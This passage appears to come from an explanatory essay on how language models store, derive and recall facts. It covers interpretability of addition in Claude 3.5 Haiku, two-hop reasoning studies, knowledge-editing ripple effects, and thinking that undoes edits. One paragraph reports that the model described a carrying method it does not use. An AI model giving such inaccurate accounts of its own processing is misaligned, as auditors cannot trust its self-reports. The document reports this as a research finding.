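where "mod 10" means keeping only the last digit. For 36 + 59, the right-hand column gives 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. The next column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. A column can never total more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry never exceeds 1, however long the numbers are.

A table of all the sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits would need 10⁴⁰ entries. The table of one-digit sums has only 100 entries, each with 19 possible values, so storing it takes at most 100 · log₂ 19 bits, or about 425. A child who has learned the one-digit table looks up the answer to 6 + 9 but regenerates the answer to 36 + 59.

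Time and working space limit how many sums the child can do, but the size of the store doesn't. The rule takes one step per column, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to compute each token. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results, until it reaches the longest text it can process.

However many answers a model derives, they contain no more information about the world than its store does. Suppose a model has stored the birth years of 1,000 people. It can compare the birth years of 499,500 pairs, but all of those answers follow from 1,000 numbers, and none of them concerns a 1,001st person. Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality:

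I(world; answers) ≤ I(world; store)

Here I(X; Y) is the number of bits of information that Y gives about X. The inequality holds as long as the questions don't add new facts. A fact that doesn't follow from anything else, such as an obscure chemist's birthday, therefore still takes up some of the limited number of bits the weights can hold.

Answers derived from the same stored belief also share its errors. A child who has memorised 6 + 9 as 14 will get a sum wrong whenever a column requires adding 6 and 9, and correcting that one mistake corrects all those sums. Knowledge editing would be much easier if models held all their beliefs this way.

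### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation made of features. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They drew a graph of which features influence which, and checked such graphs by suppressing features in the original model.

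The model uses a table but not the carrying rule. Some features use the rough size of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. Others handle only the last digits, and one of them responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off, as it is here, as long as it is less than 5 away from the right answer.

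When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had evidently learned the textbook explanation separately from the method it uses. So an auditor can't find out how a model derives an answer just by asking it.

The model also uses its entry for 6 and 9 in texts that don't look like sums. The same feature was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and when it gave the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave the year as 1998. They changed the activations only temporarily, but permanently changing the weights behind the feature would presumably affect sums, timetables and citations.

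Other models also seem to combine size with repeating patterns. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, reports that GPT-J represents numbers as points on a helix, and that researchers found the same structure in three different kinds of model. The position along a helix can represent a number's size, and the position around it can represent something that repeats, such as the last digit. GPT-J gets 80.5 percent of two-digit sums right, whereas following the carrying rule would give the right answer every time. A model can therefore produce an answer to every sum without being reliable.

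### Beer in the fridge

Implied beliefs, like sums, are unlimited in number. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101 and so on. She would agree with each of these claims if asked, and be surprised to learn that one was false, but it is implausible that she has stored each of them separately.

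The list is long even without beliefs about large numbers. Cynthia has beliefs about the beers' location, price, brand, number and type of container. Nine such variables with ten possible values each give a billion closely related beliefs. Storing just 1 percent of them would take 10 million entries for one minor set of facts.

Representationalists can reply that only a few of these are core beliefs. Cynthia might store "There are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the door is in the fridge, so she can quickly derive the rest.

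Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, thinks this reply creates more problems than it solves. If nearly all beliefs are derived, then few are stored as representations, although representationalists usually describe storage as the normal case. The reply also seems to attribute too many beliefs to people. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3. But most people don't believe this before they add up the digits. They are only disposed to come to believe it. And since everything follows from a contradiction, a person with two conflicting beliefs would arguably believe everything.

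Schwitzgebel's last objection matters most for the study of models. Cynthia might have stored the claim about beer or the claim about Lucky Lager, or both, or she might derive both from something else. He sees no evidence for a sharp line between core and derived beliefs, and he doubts that anyone could realistically test for one with existing methods. A difference in how quickly people answer questions about beer and about Lucky Lager, for example, might only reflect how long they take to process the words.

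Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, answered an earlier version of this argument, in which someone believes that there are eight planets. In their view, it is an ordinary empirical question whether this person has also stored the belief that there are fewer than 127 planets. Inference takes time, so if people have stored only the first claim, they should judge it faster than the second, other things being equal. They concede that other things are not always equal, since recalling the password for a website one hasn't used in a while may take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush.

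Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. If he kept these beliefs in different fragments, he could hold all three without noticing the conflict. This also suggests an answer to the point about contradictions, since people can't derive anything from two beliefs that they never bring together.

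Response times are little use for a transformer, because it sends every token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. But researchers can change one intermediate step in a model's processing and leave the rest of the question as it was, which they can't do with Cynthia.

### Replacing Texas with California

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, making its answer a derived belief. Or training may have linked Dallas and the word "capital" directly to Austin, perhaps because similar sentences appeared many times in the training data. Researchers call such a link a shortcut, and using it is lookup. Replacing Texas with California partway through the model's computation should change the answer to "Sacramento" if the model goes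 through Texas, but the answer should remain "Austin" if it uses only a shortcut.

To try this, the Anthropic researchers found the features for California by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left Texas largely unchanged, but the model no longer named a capital.

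So the model does derive Austin from Texas. The same graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses both routes at once. This answers Schwitzgebel's doubt about testing, at least for models, but supports his doubt about a sharp line between core and derived beliefs, because the belief about Austin is a mix of the two.

The swap alone would not have revealed the shortcut, because a strong enough push towards California can override a direct link to Austin, just as a ROME edit may outweigh what other layers have stored. The researchers had to push harder in some swaps than in others, and in those the replacement was not a US state.

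### Which answers go through a middle step

A single prompt can't show how common either route is. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) studied 18 kinds of two-step question, all of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)). For example, *f* might map a film to its director and *g* the director to a year of birth. The model saw ten examples of the task and then had to answer a new question directly.

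Models often got two-step questions wrong even when they could answer each step separately. Llama 3 3B failed on between 20 and 100 percent of such questions, depending on the task. Across four tasks, the failure rate fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent for the largest, which has 405 billion parameters and did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model.

For the questions that Llama 3 3B got right, Khandelwal and Pavlick read its internal vectors as words, layer by layer, and looked for the intermediate answer. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", for example, they expected to find "authentic" before "auténtico". The intermediate word did appear in nearly all questions of this kind. When the question asked for the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no trace of the director's name.

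Each answer's score was 1 divided by the best rank that the middle value reached in any layer. In 82 percent of cases, the middle value either ranked first or second (a score of at least 0.5) or never reached the top ten (a score below 0.1). Most answers therefore fell clearly into one group or the other, even though the Dallas example shows that one answer can have two routes.

The arrangement of the model's learned vectors predicted which kind of answer a task would produce. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single shift *t* that leads from the question's vector to the answer's vector:

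(vector for *x*) + *t* ≈ (vector for the answer)

The better one shift worked for the whole task, the weaker the trace of the middle value, and this accounted for about 65 percent of the variation between tasks. It seems that a model can skip a step if its vectors are already arranged the right way. A missing trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, because the model might represent the director in a form that doesn't read as a name. But a second way of reading the vectors gave similar results, as did interventions on the model.

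Two-step questions about real films and capitals have another weakness as evidence, because the training data may have contained the answer to the whole question.

### Two facts that never occurred together

Invented facts avoid this problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a city). They taught the facts, in 30 wordings, to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the two-step question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then asked the same question about the other 243 pairs.

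The models had learned the individual facts, and they did well when they could first write down the name of the spouse. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. Other ways of supplying the two facts worked better:

| Source of the two facts | Direct answer to the two-step question |
|---|---|
| Further training, in separate documents | No better than chance |
| Further training, in the same document | Successful |
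| The prompt | Successful |
| One from original training, one from further training | Often correct |

The last row is the best evidence that large models derive answers. Balesni and colleagues taught a model that Python was the favourite programming language of a man called Kevin, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model often answered correctly. No training text had linked this Kevin to Python's creator, so the model could not have retrieved a stored answer.

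The failure in the first row is harder to explain, and it does not seem to come from the model storing the two facts in the wrong order. Order could matter because a transformer runs through its layers only once per token, so it can use the name "Hay" to find her birthplace only if the marriage is stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models would get about half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. The model still failed, and it failed again when they trained it to represent the spouse's name in a middle layer.

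Training a model from scratch doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled up to 97 percent of single facts but answered only about 1 percent of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better.

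*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that models often retrieve the middle person correctly but don't use the result in their higher layers. One possible reason is that a model learns about Hay from sentences that contain her name, which enters at the bottom of the network as a token. In the question about Russ, Hay is represented only by an internal vector partway through the network, and the later layers may not be able to use that vector to find her birthplace.

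A result in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) fits this explanation. Zhang and Chen tested models on questions whose middle entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped transformer, which runs its layers more than once, both answered almost none of them. They then designed looped models called Baton, which turn the middle entity back into a token embedding before the second loop. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers.

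However, language models normally learn to predict every token, and when Baton was trained this way, its accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second step, although the model still recalled both facts. So a network can hold two facts and have a design that allows it to combine them, but still lose the ability to do so as training continues.

A model with too little training has difficulty combining facts even when they are in the prompt. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* describes a test with seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. After training on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters answered about half of these questions correctly, where guessing would get a third. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The models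 that Balesni and colleagues used had far more training, which probably explains why they could combine facts in the prompt.

It is less clear why Claude 3.5 Haiku can get from Dallas to Austin through Texas when other models can't get from Russ to Showing. Ordinary text often mentions Dallas, Texas and Austin together. Karmim and colleagues suggest that related facts in one long document might replace explicit practice with two-step questions, but they couldn't test this with invented biographies. The model may also have stored well-known facts in several layers, so that at least one copy of the second fact comes late enough to be useful.

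### When one of the facts changes

Whether an edit changes an answer depends on how the model produces that answer. Suppose an engineer edits a model to believe that the capital of Texas is Houston, then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model should now answer "Houston" if it first identifies the state as Texas, but it will still answer "Austin" if it relies on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In a model with both routes, they compete, and the answer may depend on the wording of the question.

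Researchers began testing such ripple effects systematically in 2023. RippleEdits, by Cohen, Biran and colleagues, contains about 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods of the time often failed to produce such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

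MQuAKE, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, uses questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. If the United Kingdom gets a new prime minister, for example, a model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. ROME and MEMIT were good at teaching GPT-J the new facts, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell from over 40 percent before the edits to under 10 percent afterwards.

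The models in these tests are old, but the later experiments with invented facts help explain the results. A fact in the prompt is available at every layer while the model answers, which would explain why stating it there works so well. A model can also draw consequences from a fact that an engineer has trained into its weights, as the example of Kevin and Python shows, provided that it learned the second fact in its original training. Combining two recent edits is much harder, because the model learned neither fact in its original training.

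Kevin is also an easy case because the model had no earlier belief about his favourite language. By contrast, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome competes with whatever else in the model still links the tower to Paris.

*Position* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that engineers can keep updates in separate adapters and combine them when necessary if the facts depend on each other. If one adapter has learned who someone's spouse is and another where the spouse lives, combining the two should not enable the model to say where the first person's spouse lives.

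The engineer could also write the consequences into the training text. Karmim and colleagues tried nine versions of this. They divided their invented people into two groups and added two-step statements about only one group. In some versions, the added text named the person in the middle, for example by giving both the name of someone's friend and the friend's birthday. Others left the name out, and some presented the facts as subject–relation–object triples instead of sentences. The table shows the percentage of questions that the GPT-2 model answered correctly after training on each of three of these versions.

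| Added text | Two-step questions, group with added text | Two-step questions, other group | Single facts, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the middle person | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| Sentences that leave out the middle person | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as triples | 76 | 1 | 82 |

The added text helped only with questions about the people it described. For everyone else, accuracy on two-step questions stayed at chance in all nine versions, and accuracy on three-step questions stayed at chance for both groups. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people and not a general way of combining facts. The difference between the first two rows also suggests this. Text that named the middle person gave the model every step but taught it almost nothing about combining them, while text that left the name out linked the first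 person directly to the answer, a shortcut the models probably learned.

The added text also left less room in training for ordinary biographies. With one format that used only triples, the model's recall of single facts about the other group fell to 40 percent. These were small models trained on invented data with only two kinds of relationship between people, so the numbers won't carry over to large models. But for models like these, an engineer who wants an edit to have consequences has to teach those consequences one by one, and may damage other beliefs in the process.

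### Editing as belief revision

Teaching the consequences one by one requires knowing what they are. RippleEdits and MQuAKE test consequences that follow with certainty, but most new facts only make other claims more or less likely. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that editing a model is a form of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should adjust their beliefs to new information. Under one classical theory, the person should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. Philosophers have proposed many ways to identify these beliefs but have not agreed on one.

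Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from facts in Wikidata, a public database, to get a case with definite answers. In this world, a person's education affects their likely occupation, and their place of birth affects their likely citizenship. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world. They gave the same data to a statistical model that follows the rules of probability exactly, and used that model as the standard for how beliefs should change.

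The statistical model computes the probability of an occupation by going through every place where the person might have studied:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

Suppose a model assigns a 95 percent probability to Arthur Green having attended a school of architecture and 5 percent to his having attended a law school. If 80 percent of people who attend the architecture school and 2 percent of those who attend the law school become architects, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.95 · 0.80 + 0.05 · 0.02, or about 76 percent. An edit that makes the law school 95 percent likely should reduce this to 0.05 · 0.80 + 0.95 · 0.02, or about 6 percent. Green could still be an architect after the edit, so a test limited to consequences that follow with certainty would leave out his job.

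Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a small adapter, which taught it the new facts every time and hardly affected its answers about other people. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the edited model agreed with the statistical model only 1 percent of the time. For instance, learning that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University should have changed the model's most likely occupation for her from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model didn't even become more confident in the sentence that states the new fact and ends with "is true".

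This result shows how narrow an edit can be, but the standard is demanding. In the statistical model, occupation depends only on education, so sentences about Coates's own job count for no more than sentences about anyone else from the same school. A person who had often read that Coates was a producer might reasonably still believe it after learning they had been wrong about her education. The transformer was also small and, even before the edit, had not learned what words like "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues expect a larger model might do better.

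Outside an artificial world, there is usually no formula for the right answer. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and the new fact doesn't settle which. Hase and colleagues point out that simple edits can raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they could live in many other places. If the moon were made of cheese, it would be unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

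The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believes. Someone who has seen every object in the world except one, and has found every raven to be black, can be certain that all ravens are black if the last object turns out to be a green apple. Someone with millions of objects still to see learns almost nothing about ravens from the same apple. Two models could therefore respond differently to the same edit and both be rational, but a test with a single correct answer would mark one of them wrong.

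Teaching a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome doesn't specify whether workers moved the tower there or built it there. The model can keep most of its beliefs about the 1889 World's Fair if the tower was moved, since it would still have stood in Paris during the fair, but has to revise them if the tower was built in Rome.

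## Facts that a model recalls only after thinking

A two-step question about Russ's spouse becomes easier once the model has written down the spouse's name, because every layer can then use it. Thinking also helps with one-step questions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, though the reason is less obvious because there is no intermediate answer to write down. Models that get such questions wrong when they answer immediately often get them right after thinking, so a wrong immediate answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

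### Encoded facts and known facts

A model may fail to name the venue because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but the question doesn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often each happens in 13 models. They call a fact encoded if the weights contain it, and call bringing it out recall. Their test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

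The researchers couldn't inspect the weights of models such as GPT-5, so they used the models' outputs to test whether facts were encoded. They gave each model the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the bassist's name. They counted a fact as encoded if the model got it right in at least one of these settings without thinking. They reasoned that a model should produce a fact most easily in the context where the fact appeared in training.

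A fact counts as known only if the model answers four questions that come without the Wikipedia text. Two of them ask for the bassist in different words, and two ask which band he formed with the three musicians. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these. Each model answered every question eight times, which gives the question a grade:

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

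The grade excludes vague and partly correct answers, and the model passes if *g* is above 0.5. Asking the four questions with and without thinking sorts the facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
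| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about a third. Thinking recovered 58 percent of these facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 64 percent for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think, the share recovered ranged from 40 to 65 percent.

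These numbers depend on a lenient definition of "encoded" and a strict definition of "known". A model that answers three of the four questions about Love and Money has recalled something, but the fact still counts as a failure. The Wikipedia text might also help a model guess the answer. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model got only 14 percent right, so the text can't help much. But a stronger model may guess better from it.

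Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma family, encoding failures fell from 85 to 23 percent as the models grew, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent. But the largest model also had far more facts to recall. The smallest model failed to recall about 90 percent of the facts it had encoded, even with thinking, while the largest failed to recall 41 percent. So recall improved with size in this family, though it remained much worse than in the strongest models.

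Facts that few people look up are especially hard for a model to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5 percent from the most-read fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the least-read pages and 84.6 percent from the most-read ones. Thinking added 20.1 percentage points for the least-read pages and 11.3 for the most-read. An engineer who gets a wrong answer about an obscure person could therefore easily conclude that there is nothing to edit, even though the model has stored the fact.

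### Questions asked backwards

Wikipedia's article names Love and Money before Bobby Paterson. From this text, a left-to-right model therefore learns to produce "Paterson" after reading about the band, but not to produce the band's name after reading about Paterson. This can lead to the reversal curse.

All but one of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when asked in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74 percent in the other. But when the questions were multiple-choice and the models could choose the band from four options, nine did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to produce the answer in one of them.

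This seems too strong, because a multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt. A model that reads "Love and Money" among the options can start from the band, recall Paterson and notice that he matches the question. It needs only the association it learned in the original direction. Success on these questions shows that the fact is in the weights and that the reversed question alone fails to bring it out, but not that the model could get from Paterson to the band without help.

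Thinking may get around the problem in a similar way, since a model can list several bands and check each one. With thinking, the difference between GPT-5's direct and reversed recall fell from nine percentage points to two.

The wording of a question, unlike its direction, had no significant effect in 104 statistical tests, which compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more conversational ones. Facts that a model has learned in ordinary training seem to be much less sensitive to wording than facts that an engineer has edited into it.

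### Thinking with nothing in it

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models answer single-step questions. They tested three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. The questions came from two sets of 1,000. SimpleQA-Verified contains hard questions on many subjects, while EntityQuestions uses simple templates, such as who wrote a given book or who a given person is married to.

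The researchers collected up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions for which at least one answer was right. This measures whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Thinking raised the count for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions labelled as multi-step or requiring reasoning did not benefit more than the others, although there were too few to compare precisely. Breaking a question into parts therefore can't be the main reason why thinking helped.

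To test whether the content of the thinking matters, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's own thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. The share of single answers that were correct rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

Filler tokens can help a model recall a fact because the model computes new vectors for each one, and these can carry information about the question even though the filler contains none. This gives the model more processing before it produces the first word of its answer. Hochman and colleagues found that recalling even a simple fact can take several layers, so some facts plausibly need more steps than one pass allows.

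The length of the filler itself matters. When the researchers inserted "Let me think." only once, the model did worse than with the longer filler, even though thinking was switched on in both cases. So the improvement does not come only from switching thinking on, which might help by itself if the model had more training in that mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, results improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then got worse.

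One example is the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington was inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't run, and then correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 with long filler, but not with a single "Let me think." In this case, the thinking apparently helped only by taking up space.

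With real thinking, the model scored about 28 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 57 percent on EntityQuestions, on nearly the same questions. Filler therefore seems to account for most of the improvement in single answers. But no length of filler fully matched real thinking on the researchers' main measure, which gives more weight to answers that appear only after many attempts. Some of the benefit must therefore come from what the model writes.

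### Related facts as a cue

When the model thinks about a single-step question, it lists possible answers, plans searches and mentions related facts, but rarely writes anything like a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming. Similarly, thinking of one word helps people recall related words.

The test had to prevent the thinking from giving away the answer. The researchers used another model to list the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while thinking. They removed facts that only repeated the question, and then any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then gave the model the remaining list and asked the question again, both with thinking switched off and with the list in place of the thinking.

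In both conditions, the model did considerably better with the list than with meaningless text of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with the much shorter list worked as well as full thinking. The answer could still appear in the list in some other connection, so the researchers also removed every fact that mentioned it. This reduced the benefit, but the model still did considerably better than with meaningless text.

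In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed all ten kings and gave the right answer, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off. It again answered "Birendra". When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

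The list of kings, like the Wikipedia text in the encoding test, is material that often surrounds the answer in training data, and the model reads it just before answering. Calderon and colleagues supplied the Wikipedia text, but a thinking model writes the list itself. A Hopfield network similarly needs a cue close enough to the stored pattern to recall it, and thinking may let a model improve its own cue.

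The cues a model writes for itself can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each piece of thinking using a model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was invented. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, plotting the success rate after thinking with invented facts against the rate after thinking without them. A line through the points would have a slope of 1 if invented facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86. The effect is real but considerably smaller than in the first comparison. It is also still a correlation, because the researchers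 did not insert false facts and measure the result.

Keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on EntityQuestions. This requires checking every fact, so it is more an illustration than a practical method.

### A stored fact reached by a generated route

Nothing else that a model knows implies the year of Pennington's induction. By the counting argument, a model that reliably gives 2018 must have information about that year in its weights, so the answer comes from lookup. But the model generates the thinking that leads to the answer anew each time, and that thinking may vary. Recall after thinking therefore combines regeneration with lookup, since the model generates the surrounding details and then looks up the fact. GENESIS works in the opposite order, looking up a record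 and then regenerating the details around it.

This account assumes that the model had stored the answer, and had not inferred or guessed it. That is doubtful for the king of Nepal. A model may have stored only who succeeded whom, and counted along the list to work out that Birendra was the tenth king. "Tenth king" would then be a derived belief, even though the question looks like a single step. Pennington's year could be a lucky guess, since the wrong answer was only one year off.

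The results for facts that a model had not encoded give a rough idea of how many facts it can recover by guessing and inference. Thinking recovered only 5 to 20 percent of these, compared with 40 to 65 percent of encoded facts that the model could not recall directly. For GPT-5, the rates were about 17 and 64 percent, so if guessing and inference worked equally well for both kinds of fact, they would explain roughly a quarter of what it recovered. The true proportion could be higher, because a model that lacks a fact often also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. The lower rate is also based on only about 100 facts.

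Lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation because, in most of the models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts. Guessing would produce a correct answer now and then, but not almost every time. Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma models, which had no such training, to reason step by step. Three of the four were then more likely to get a question right at least once but less likely to get it right consistently, which looks like guessing.

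But consistency doesn't rule out inference. EntityQuestions provides somewhat better evidence, because the researchers picked four kinds of relation with many possible answers, such as the author of a book. Most of the recovered answers probably come from stored facts, but to settle the proportion, researchers would need a model trained on invented facts that nothing else implies.

### Edits that disappear when the model thinks

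An engineer who teaches a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome usually checks the answer it gives without thinking first. If the model can think, it may write about Gustave Eiffel, the 1889 World's Fair and the Seine, which could lead it back to "Paris". The edit would then have changed an answer but not a belief, because the working definition requires a belief to appear in the model's reasoning too. Thinking could also bring out a new fact that the model doesn't give immediately. Engineers therefore have to test an edit both with and without thinking.

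*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) did this for three locate-then-edit methods on Qwen3-32B, using three sets of new facts. FictBio contains plausible updates, such as a new chief executive for McDonald's, and uses fictional people so that the model has no earlier beliefs about them. The set from MQuAKE contains false claims, many of them implausible. ReCoE also contains false claims, but its questions require reasoning with them, such as comparing or counting. The table shows the percentage of FictBio and MQuAKE questions to which the model gave the new answer. The last row is for ordinary further training on questions and answers about the new facts.

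| Method | FictBio, no thinking | FictBio, thinking | MQuAKE, no thinking | MQuAKE, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |
| Further training | 100 | 96.5 | 100 | 99.3 |

All three locate-then-edit methods looked successful on these two sets only when the model answered without thinking. On ReCoE, their accuracy was lower even without thinking, and thinking reduced it by more than half, from 41.8 to 18.7 percent for AlphaEdit. Thinking hardly lowered accuracy after the further training, so it doesn't undo every change to the weights. The edits hadn't simply broken the model's ability to think, either. After ROME edits on FictBio, the model answered 76.3 percent of questions about neighbouring facts correctly without thinking and 88.6 percent with it, compared with 97.0 percent before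 the edits. Thinking therefore helped the model recall some of these facts, which suggests that the edits had made them harder to recall without erasing them.

Sensitivity to wording probably explains some of the failures. ROME and its successors change a model so that the new answer follows a particular prompt, but a thinking model puts many other words between the prompt and its answer. Even without thinking, rephrasing the FictBio questions lowered ROME's success from 90.3 to 37.7 percent and AlphaEdit's from 96.5 to 63.2 percent. Thinking lowered success much further. Priming by related facts could account for the rest, but Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

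Further training also reduced the model's accuracy on MQuAKE's questions about neighbouring facts, from 96.5 percent to 52.7 percent without thinking. The researchers' own method avoids much of this damage. It presents each new fact in a background story and trains the model on questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. When the model was trained only on final answers, it handled the plausible updates well with thinking, but its accuracy on MQuAKE's multi-step questions fell from 89.0 percent without thinking to 43.6 percent with it. In one case, the model recalled the new claim about whom Harry Kendall Thaw had married, called it "fictional" in its thinking and returned to its earlier belief. Training the model on examples of thinking as well as on answers raised its accuracy with thinking to 83.0 percent.

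The earlier *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) also found that edits did poorly in a model that thinks. The researchers edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B one fact at a time, using 100 false facts from each of two datasets. After editing with ROME, the model gave the new answer for 36 percent of the facts in one dataset and 30 percent in the other. With AlphaEdit, it did so for 43 and 31 percent. The researchers did not test the same model with thinking switched off, so these results can't show how much thinking was to blame. They also limited the model's output to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some answers short.

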